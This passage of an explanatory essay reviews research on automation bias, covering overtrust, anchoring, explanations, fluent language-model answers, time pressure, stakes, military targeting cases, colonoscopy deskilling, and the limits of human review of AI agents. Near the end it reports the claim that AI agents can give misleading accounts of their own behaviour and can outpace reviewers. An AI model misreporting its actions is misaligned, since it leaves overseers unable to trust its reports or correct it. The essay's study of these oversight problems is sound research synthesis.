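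Generosity is unlikely to explain the cooperation, since few players who were equally distrustful of the stranger cooperated without advice. However, nobody could know the right answer when the advice arrived, so Schreck and colleagues treat following counterintuitive advice as an indicator of overtrust. This indicator does not show that people accepted wrong advice.

It is also uncertain how much the AI label matters. Klingbeil's team found a significant effect only for advice labelled as AI, but a student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), used a simplified version of the game and found no significant difference between advice from ChatGPT and advice from another participant. The advisers and the game both differed from those in Klingbeil's study, so the thesis is not a failed replication, but it gives some reason for caution about the idea that people defer especially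 to machines.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees pulls their own estimate too far towards it. A doctor who would have put the chance of pneumonia at 40% may, after seeing a program's estimate of 80%, start from that figure and come down only to 65%. Some movement towards the program's figure is reasonable if the figure carries information, so only the movement that the information doesn't justify counts as anchoring.

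Seeing the advice first can also change what the operator looks for. A mark on an X-ray may lead the doctor to ask whether that patch is pneumonia, when the better question may be what is wrong with the patient. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that users rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming a view. They add that searching images or text can tire people, who may then look only at what the AI has highlighted. A doctor who does this could miss a collapsed lung elsewhere on the X-ray.

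A natural way to test for anchoring is to vary whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgement, while keeping the advice the same. But people who must answer first have also had to study the case, which makes it easier for them to compare the advice with the evidence. The effect of order may therefore come partly from that effort.

### Low confidence in one's own judgement

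Goddard and colleagues reviewed the older research in 2012. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, the review found that people who are confident in their own decisions rely less on automated advice, and that a general tendency to trust was the strongest driver of reliance.

Deferring when unsure is often sensible, but it does harm when people underrate their own accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and a program in 70%, and their errors are independent. Only the program is right in 14% of cases (0.7 × 0.2), and only the doctor is right in 24% (0.8 × 0.3), so when they disagree, the program is right just 37% of the time. If the doctor believes their own accuracy is only 60%, they will wrongly conclude that the program has a 61% chance of being right. They will then defer in every disagreement, and their accuracy will fall from 80% to 70%. Better information about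 the program would not help, because the doctor already knows exactly how accurate it is.

Experience does not reliably protect against overreliance. Jovchevski and colleagues contrast the mammography experiment, in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI, with a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Perhaps years of practice raise people's confidence in their equipment as well as in themselves.

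### Effort or overtrust?

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, set out the main alternative to the effort account. Jovchevski and colleagues quote them as describing automation bias and complacency as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system". In the earlier model of when checking pays off, the effort account concerns how much effort checking takes (c), and the overtrust account concerns how often the operator believes the advice is wrong (q). A doctor might leave the file closed for either reason. To separate the two, an experiment has to change either c or q and hold the other constant.

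Maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort of checking the AI's advice, and reliance changed. Reliance also changed in a lie-detection experiment that varied what participants knew about the AI, even though the transcripts took no more effort to read with this information than without it. Neither the effort of checking nor what people know about the AI can therefore fully explain reliance.

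Skitka tested whether people still favour the computer when the contrary evidence is in front of them. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other failing. They made 18 choices, and for each they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students chose the more reliable source. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01.

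Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions because they failed to check the gauges, not because they read the gauges and discounted them. The bias disappeared when students were given scenarios that spared them the effort of looking for evidence. But the scenarios also stated how reliable the computer was, so students could not overrate it. Either change could explain why the bias disappeared, so the result supports the effort account less than it seems to.

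The flight simulator questionnaires are also ambiguous. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), and students who believed the aid improved their accuracy followed more (0.59). This fits the overtrust account, but the students answered after the flights. A student who watched the gauges would have caught more of the aid's mistakes, and so would have made fewer errors and rated the aid lower.

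On average, the students thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Overestimating the aid's accuracy therefore cannot explain why they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, despite knowing that the gauges were perfect.

In *Bias in the Loop*, the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues highlight, participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse-gas reports. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI made fewer corrections. Some had completed the attitude survey a week earlier, so their attitudes were recorded before they made any errors in the task. However, people who like AI may also differ from others in other ways.

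The two accounts may describe different stages of a decision. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, early experiments by Skitka's team found that when all the relevant information was in plain view, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted whether people followed the advice. When people had to look for the information, that belief was a fairly weak predictor, and attention and effort mattered more. Effort would then largely determine whether the doctor opens the file, and trust would determine what the doctor does after seeing the scar. Recording where operators look or what they open would help test this, because an operator who studied the contrary evidence and still followed the advice was not just avoiding the work of finding it.

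### When explanations help and when they backfire

Many systems explain their advice, for instance by listing the features that counted most or by writing a justification. These explanations often make operators less likely to notice mistakes, although designers hope they will help. Schreck and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues suggesting that explanations can make people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it is correct.

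Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review excluded conference papers, so it misses much of the computer science research on explanations.

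The effect arises partly because an explanation supports the answer the system has already given, even when that answer is wrong. Even an explanation of the system's weaknesses can reassure operators. In another experiment by Dzindolet's team, participants trusted an aid more after learning why it might err, although the experimenters had told them it made twice as many errors as they did.

People can also rely on an AI's explanation instead of checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 paid online workers each considered eight factual claims, along with an AI's verdict and two source documents they could click to open. They rated the documents the most useful source of information in every condition, but used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. They then returned to the documents mainly when the explanation seemed thin or flawed, so a wrong explanation that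 read well would not have prompted them to look.

Explanations reduce overreliance when they make a wrong answer easy to detect. The highlighted routes in the maze experiments did this for the largest mazes, which are hard to solve even though a route through them is easy to check. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. This seems to be the reverse of the maze result because the explanations were of a different kind. They showed which features had influenced the AI, and judging whether those features support the answer requires much of the knowledge needed to answer in the first place.

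Making advice easy to check may not be enough to prevent overreliance. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, which used recordings of brain activity, found that people overrelied on advice when decisions were mentally demanding, and that explanations had no significant effect whether decisions were demanding or not. The form of the underlying data may also matter. Ziadeh and Knoche cite a study in which people were better at detecting wrong recommendations when the data came in categories rather than as ordered values such as age or price.

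An explanation can raise operators' accuracy without helping them detect errors. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and operators accept 70% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. They make 68 correct decisions, 56 by accepting right advice and 12 by rejecting wrong advice. If an explanation only makes the advice more persuasive, raising both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, the total increases to 64 + 10 = 74. The operators score higher because the aid is usually right, but they accept more wrong advice and are no better at recognising it.

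### Fluent answers from language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give both their advice and their reasons in polished prose. When a person speaks fluently and confidently about a difficult subject, that is some evidence that they know it, because most people who don't would struggle to do so. But a language model can write equally well in support of a right or a wrong answer, so readers who treat its fluency as a sign of accuracy trust it too much.

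A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the model's decision process. For example, a model might report pneumonia because the referral letter mentioned it, but justify the diagnosis by describing the lungs. A doctor who found the description convincing would gain confidence for a reason unrelated to the model's decision.

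There is little direct evidence that fluency causes overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent and assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. In *Show me the evidence*, where a language model wrote the explanations, participants who trusted the AI more made more use of its explanations, and those who trusted it less made more use of the documents. This is only an association. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would need to give people the same advice and reasons in polished and in clumsy prose.

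Links to sources are a common safeguard, but people seldom follow them. *Show me the evidence* describes an earlier experiment in which participants opened a source for only 22–28% of a language model's answers. Listing sources was still associated with less overreliance, possibly because participants recognised the sources as credible. The researchers had selected those sources for quality. When a chatbot selects the sources, users may accept a claim because the source is reputable, even if the linked page doesn't make that claim.

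### Do the findings apply to experts?

Many of these experiments used students or crowd workers, who lose little if they are wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that this may account for much of the automation bias found in research on AI that explains its advice. Crowd workers often want to finish as many tasks as possible, and a typical experiment might ask them to judge whether a criminal will reoffend, a decision they will never make at work. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts the system was meant for.

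Ziadeh and Knoche's survey groups studies of automation bias by participants and task. Of the studies that found it, five used crowd workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Two more used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but on tasks unlike their work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on realistic tasks. These counts are approximate because the survey gives a total of nine studies that found bias, but its groups add up to ten.

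The model of checking supports part of this criticism. If an error has almost no consequences for a participant, even a quick check is not worth the effort, and accepting the advice is reasonable. Experiments with such low stakes can show that effort and beliefs affect reliance, but their rates of overreliance should not be applied to hospitals or cockpits.

Experts can also rely too much on automated advice. The participants in the 1992 engine-fire study were pilots, and the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment sometimes replaced their own correct estimates with the AI's wrong ones. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. Experts in experiments lack some of the usual stakes, since no real patient or passenger depends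 on their decisions.

The survey cannot show why the effect was weaker among experts. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present condition, so the difficulty of the task may explain some of the difference. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend repeating existing studies with different groups of people. If crowd workers and experts did the same task, with and without a real penalty for mistakes, researchers could tell whether knowledge or motivation explains the weaker effect.

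## What does time pressure do to reliance?

People under time pressure tend to rely more on automated advice, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they also accept more wrong advice. The results differ partly because "pressure" can mean a deadline for each case, a heavy load of cases or parallel tasks, or high stakes, and each of these affects checking differently.

### Deadlines, workloads and stakes

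A deadline can make a check impossible. If the doctor has 30 seconds to act on the false pneumonia report and the patient's file takes a minute to open, the doctor can't check the old X-ray in it. The doctor can still look again at the marked patch, but that may not reveal the mistake.

Under a heavy workload, people can still check any one piece of advice, but each check takes time they need for other work. A doctor who sees 60 patients in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each. Spending a minute on one file is easy, but opening all 60 takes an hour, enough time to see seven or eight patients. Parallel tasks have a similar effect, because a doctor reading a file can't watch the monitor at the next bed.

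High stakes should make operators more likely to check the advice, since they have more to lose from an error. But high stakes could also make operators doubt themselves and defer to the machine.

Time pressure can even lower reliance, because advice takes time to read, especially when it comes with an explanation. A hurried doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may ignore the program's report. The effect of a deadline may therefore depend on whether the advice arrives before or after the operator has made a judgement.

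### Advice first or own answer first

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each alien came with symptoms and rules linking them to medicines. Participants could check the AI's recommendation by working through the rules, which took about a minute. Each alien had a best medicine and an acceptable second-best one. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. The team measured overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants accepted.

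In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. One timer counted down 60 seconds for each alien, though participants could take longer. Some participants saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle, some gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and some got no advice. The figures below show the change from working without timers to working with them.

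| Condition | Overreliance | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Own answer first | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| No advice | – | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 |

Timers clearly increased overreliance when the advice came first. When participants answered first, the increase was smaller and could be due to chance. Answering first also took longer under pressure, at 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41.

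In the last column, timers lowered accuracy by 0.15 points for people without advice, but by only 0.03 for people with it. Hurried people who saw the AI's advice first did much better than hurried people without it, and slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 0.70. They accepted more bad recommendations, but following the AI more often was still a fairly good way to cope with limited time. Some of what the team counted as overreliance may also have been a willingness to settle for an acceptable medicine, which passes a quick check against the rules.

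Swaroop and colleagues attribute the effect to anchoring. In their account, a deadline makes people stop adjusting away from the AI's answer sooner. They cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which giving people more time reduced anchoring on an AI's prediction.

In a related experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues also describe, people always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Having less time to study the case before the first answer did not consistently raise reliance, and having less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually lowered it. Both sets of results fit the idea that hurried people keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if the advice comes first and their own if it comes second.

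Timers had a less clear effect in the first experiment by Swaroop's team, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without them. When the advice came first, overreliance was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed, so their later shifts without timers were a poor baseline.

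### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Pathologists are a harder test because they have experience to draw on. For *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate beside each one. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

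In the 38 cases described earlier, an expert gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it, or about 7% of assisted estimates in each condition. Time pressure therefore made no visible difference to how often this happened, but with so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed an increase from 7% to 10%.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe. When experts wrongly switched, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But the errors varied widely within each group of 19, with standard deviations of about 21 and 17 points, so the 8-point gap could well be due to chance. The team reported no significance test for it.

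There is better evidence that the countdown increased reliance in general. Across all images, a variant of the weight of advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a statistically significant difference. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the data with a model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

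These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. The experts never made a second unaided estimate, so the study can't separate changes the AI caused from the ordinary inconsistency of judging the same image twice. Hurried estimates are also less consistent, so an expert's rushed first estimate would predict the second less well even if the expert ignored the AI. The statistical model could then shift some of the lost weight to the AI, because the AI's estimates also correlate with the true values.

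As with the aliens, the advice helped more than it harmed. Without advice, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown. With advice, their error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 under it. The 2026 analysis also found that experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI, and that those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

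### Why other experiments disagree

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people use an automated aid to search for targets in a simulated drone mission. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rosbach's team cites an earlier paper by Rice, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), for the same increase in dependence.

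Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey as evidence of the opposite. In that work, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-rays of luggage. When the aid's advice came first, the shorter time reduced performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after people had inspected the X-ray themselves, the shorter time reduced performance only for those without the aid. Time pressure never improved overall performance, even with a highly reliable aid. If hurried people had simply deferred to that aid more often, their performance should have improved, as it did in Rice's experiment.

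*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* also found no increase in dependence under pressure. Accuracy was 90.4% with more time and 83.7% with less. Having the aid lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3% to 86.3%. The paper attributes the conflict with Rice's results partly to the much stronger time pressure in Rice's experiments, and partly to differences in how reliable the aid was and how hard the targets were to find. These explanations are plausible, because people have little reason to defer to an aid when they can finish the search in the time available or when the aid is mediocre.

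Another reason for the conflict is that pressure affects people's own answers as well as their use of advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the judgment of a simulated facial-recognition system and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right in 92.3% of cases.

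Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a 2-second look and in 14.8% after a 10-second look. But shorter looks made their first answers less accurate, so they disagreed with the system more often. They would therefore have changed more answers even if they had been no more likely to defer to the system when they disagreed with it.

Relying more on an aid can also be reasonable under time pressure. Suppose an aid is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and time pressure lowers a person's own accuracy from 75% to 60%. If their errors are independent, the number of disagreements rises from 35 to 44 per 100 cases, and the share of those disagreements in which the aid is right rises from 57% to 73%. A person who relies on the aid more when rushed may just be allowing for their own lower accuracy.

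Hua and colleagues found no significant effect of time pressure on whether participants accepted the system's mistakes, which is the harmful form of reliance. When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict lowered participants' accuracy by 44% after the shortest look at the faces and by 31% after the longest. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to tell whether that difference was real. Participants had unlimited time to answer, but they couldn't use it to check the verdict against the photographs because they could not look at them again.

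Reliance increased most clearly when people saw the advice alongside the case and had little time to work out their own answer, as in the alien and tissue-image tasks. Results are more mixed when people answer before seeing the advice. The effect may depend on whether the time limit reduces the time for forming a judgement or for revising it. Only Swaroop's team compared the two orders in one experiment, so this explanation needs a direct test on other tasks.

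### Does a heavy workload have the same effect?

A countdown poorly reproduces the time pressure in most workplaces. Rosbach's team points out that pathologists feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a clock on each one. Hua and colleagues mention passport control, where officers reportedly have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. An officer with a queue can process easy cases quickly and save time for a doubtful one, but a participant with a separate countdown for each case can't. Experiments with countdowns may therefore overestimate the harm, though they may also underestimate it because they don't capture the fatigue of a long shift.

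In their prescribing experiment with medical students, Lyell and colleagues varied two sources of workload, the complexity of the prescriptions and whether students were interrupted. Students accepted wrong advice in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the condition, but neither complexity nor interruptions had a significant effect on automation bias.

A later analysis of the same experiment tested whether bias came from high cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes up. Students who made omission errors had lower load than the others. They seem to have missed problems because they put in too little effort, not because they had too much to do. But measured load depends on both what a task demands and how hard a person works at it, so students who skip a check will report less load as a result. The finding makes overload an unlikely cause in that experiment, but the students had no deadline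 and no second task, so it is weak evidence about a crowded ward.

By contrast, the brain-activity study in the previous section found more overreliance when decisions were mentally demanding. Both results can be true if overreliance depends on how hard the advice itself is to judge. An interruption takes a student away from a prescription but doesn't make the reference information harder to read afterwards.

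Older research treated automation bias mainly as a problem of multitasking. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that also found it in single tasks, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. Overreliance therefore doesn't require multitasking, though multitasking may still make it worse.

Workload can also increase the use of automation without making people less critical of it. In a simulation by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, participants planned missile strikes by matching missiles to missions with help from software. When the time requirements changed late in the mission to put them under pressure, they used the software significantly more often. Their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly, so they may still have examined each suggestion.

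### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

Higher stakes make people spend longer on decisions, but the extra time doesn't always help. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answers. The AI was right on half of the reviews, though participants didn't know this. They earned 50 cents for a correct answer. On some reviews they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one, and on others they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

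When participants could lose money, they took 40% longer to give their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice. Their accuracy hardly changed. If anything, they were slightly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed, unless the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its advice.

In Haduong and Smith's study, a 30-second time limit reduced accuracy. Among participants who saw an explanation with the advice, it made them less likely both to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and to resist it when it was wrong. That pattern looks more like a poorer ability to tell good advice from bad than a general shift towards the AI, although one participant reported simply going with the AI in the timed cases. The evidence on reliance is weak, because the pressure condition significantly predicted accuracy in the study's models but neither measure of reliance.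 Participants took only about 20 seconds with the limit, compared with about 30 without it, so they rushed more than they needed to.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found a clearer harm. Fifty-two participants diagnosed a fictional bone disease in images of virtual creatures, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, but risked losing money if their accuracy fell below 90%. The second group took longer over their decisions but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses, although Johnson had expected them to catch more of its mistakes.

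In Johnson's low-stakes group, the odds of keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong were about three times higher for each standard deviation of extra time people took. In the high-stakes group, the odds were about the same however long people took. Johnson interprets this difference as people deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated under high stakes, but his estimates show only that longer deliberation stopped helping, not that it did harm. The two groups also rated the importance of the diagnosis similarly, so it is uncertain how much the life-threatening description raised the stakes in participants' minds.

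These results seem to contradict the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which higher pay reduced overreliance. The difference may come from the tasks. People can check a route through a maze by tracing it, so extra effort helps. They spot fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and a second reading is unlikely to tell them whether a review is fake. Higher stakes would then make people more eager to be right without giving them a way to check. A doctor worried about missing pneumonia can look at the old X-ray if it is in the file, but may only become less certain if there is nothing more to look at.

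### Bias or badly organised work?

Two military cases raise the question of whether an operator with no time to check shows a bias at all. During the Iraq War in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on a 2004 paper by Cummings, present the shootdowns as an example of automation bias. They report that investigations found the operators had followed the system's threat classification despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong.

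On that description, the crews had a warning and disregarded it, which resembles the strong form of automation bias. But a crew cannot tell from a general warning that the system is unreliable which classifications are wrong. If one alarm in five is false, the other four are real, and a crew that holds its fire against a real missile may die. Whether the decision was biased depends on what the crew could have learned about that aircraft before it had to act. If it had a working radio link to someone who knew the positions of friendly aircraft, and a minute to use it, the charge of bias would have support. If not, the fault would lie more with whoever sent the crew out with an unreliable system and no second source of information. Jovchevski and colleagues do not say how long the crews had.

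The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that analysts using Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, sometimes spent only seconds on a target before approving it. The Israeli military has rejected this account, saying that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Jovchevski and colleagues object to calling the approvals automation bias, but their objection applies only insofar as the analysts lacked the time for a proper check.

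Reports that analysts approved targets in seconds don't show how much time they had. An analyst who could have spent an hour on a target but approved it in seconds relied on the system uncritically. But if an analyst had hundreds of targets to clear by the end of a shift, they were working under time pressure, and the person who set that pace bears much of the responsibility. Telling these cases apart would require evidence about quotas, staffing and orders, and about what happened to analysts who worked more slowly.

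The two cases also differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. A Patriot crew facing a real missile can't safely wait. An analyst who has no time to verify a target could in principle leave it unapproved, unless orders or the threat of punishment prevented this. Lack of time therefore excuses the analyst less than it does the crew, even if neither could have checked properly.

Badly organised work can also create habits that later look like an operator's own carelessness. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, participants kept hurrying after the timers were removed, although they then had time to work through the rules. If analysts or doctors behave the same way, a manager who cuts the workload may find that people still approve the machine's answers in seconds. An observer who arrived only then would see uncritical reliance and could easily miss the earlier workload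 that caused it.

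## When is an operator forced to rely on the advice?

Operators are forced to rely on automated advice when they cannot check it, are not allowed to depart from it, or would suffer for doing so. Telling them to be more careful achieves little in these situations. The three often occur together, since an employer that sets a target for agreeing with a system will usually also penalise people who miss the target.

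### Advice the operator cannot check

A doctor who does not know how a program reads X-rays can still compare its report with the earlier X-ray in the patient's file. An operator is therefore forced to rely on an opaque system only when other evidence is also missing.

Operators often have no evidence to check a forecast against when it is made. Ross and Herman (2023), in an investigation for the health news outlet STAT, describe nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, the estimate was 16.6 days. Nobody could check that figure on the day it appeared, because her recovery had not happened yet. Her insurer still stopped paying, although by the 17th day it was easy to check the estimate against her medical notes, which recorded severe pain and showed that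 she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help.

Other mistakes cannot be detected from a single case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, a 2026 summary of an article by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II, gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was built but failed at others. It had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor at another hospital would see one plausible report at a time. To discover the fault, someone would have to compare many reports with the patients' final diagnoses.

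### Can the skill to check fade?

Operators who leave a task to a machine may lose the skill they need to do it themselves and to notice the machine's mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss among doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera. These doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

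In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed the same.

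In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that AI was the cause. The number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also questioned whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

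The workload argument is weaker than it looks. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and their number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Much of the extra work may therefore have replaced screening examinations. But the same change could also have brought in different patients, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers a major concern despite the statistical adjustments. She adds that the study has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

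The examinations with AI raise the same doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% from before the software was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. The Polish data fit two explanations. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the doctors' unaided performance had declined and the software made up only part of the loss. If so, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with doctors whom AI has already made worse.

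A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and the team measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
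| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is compatible with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The figure for the less experienced group is more uncertain, because three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from such software over time.

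The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study, and calls it an early signal. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, so that doctors practise that part less and attend more to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. They compare this with the use of calculators and autopilot, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if institutions let people lose the skills they need when the tool is absent or wrong.

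None of these studies measured whether doctors accepted wrong advice, so they offer only indirect evidence about forced reliance. Doctors would be forced to rely on the software if they could no longer recognise a flat growth, because they could not check the software however hard they tried. If they had only got used to waiting for the marker on the screen, they could start searching again. Three months seems too short to lose the ability to recognise growths, so habit is the likelier explanation if the Polish decline was real. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used polyp-detection software, which also suggests a change of habit.

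### AI agents and the limits of review

An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal, such as editing files or running programs, with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people cannot supervise agents in the way companies and regulators expect. Agents produce plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Users who receive many requests for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. Users also get less practice at the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, which is that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

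Suppose an agent takes 300 steps an hour and a reviewer needs one minute to judge each step properly. The reviewer can examine only 60 steps an hour. If mistakes are spread evenly and the reviewer recognises every mistake they look at, 80% of mistakes get through. If the agent worked twice as fast, 90% would.

Hiring a colleague could give a doctor on a crowded night time to check the patient's file. Hiring enough people to check every step of this agent's work is less practical, because it would take five full-time reviewers, and at that price there may be little reason to use the agent. Reviewers can do better by choosing what to examine, such as every payment and every deleted file, but to choose well they need a reliable account of what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. They also cite research in which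 experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The argument about volume is persuasive, but the claim that supervising agents erodes the supervisor's skills rests largely on studies of other kinds of automation and on users' self-reports. Reliance is forced when an employer requires people to sign off work that arrives faster than they can follow it. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading a request they could have read in ten seconds is relying on the agent uncritically, but isn't forced to.

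### When the operator may not depart

An institution can take away the operator's choice in several ways. A hospital might require nurses to draw blood after every sepsis alert, or buy software that has no way to record a disagreement. It might also let the system's answer take effect unless someone intervenes in time, or set staff a target for how closely their decisions match the system's.

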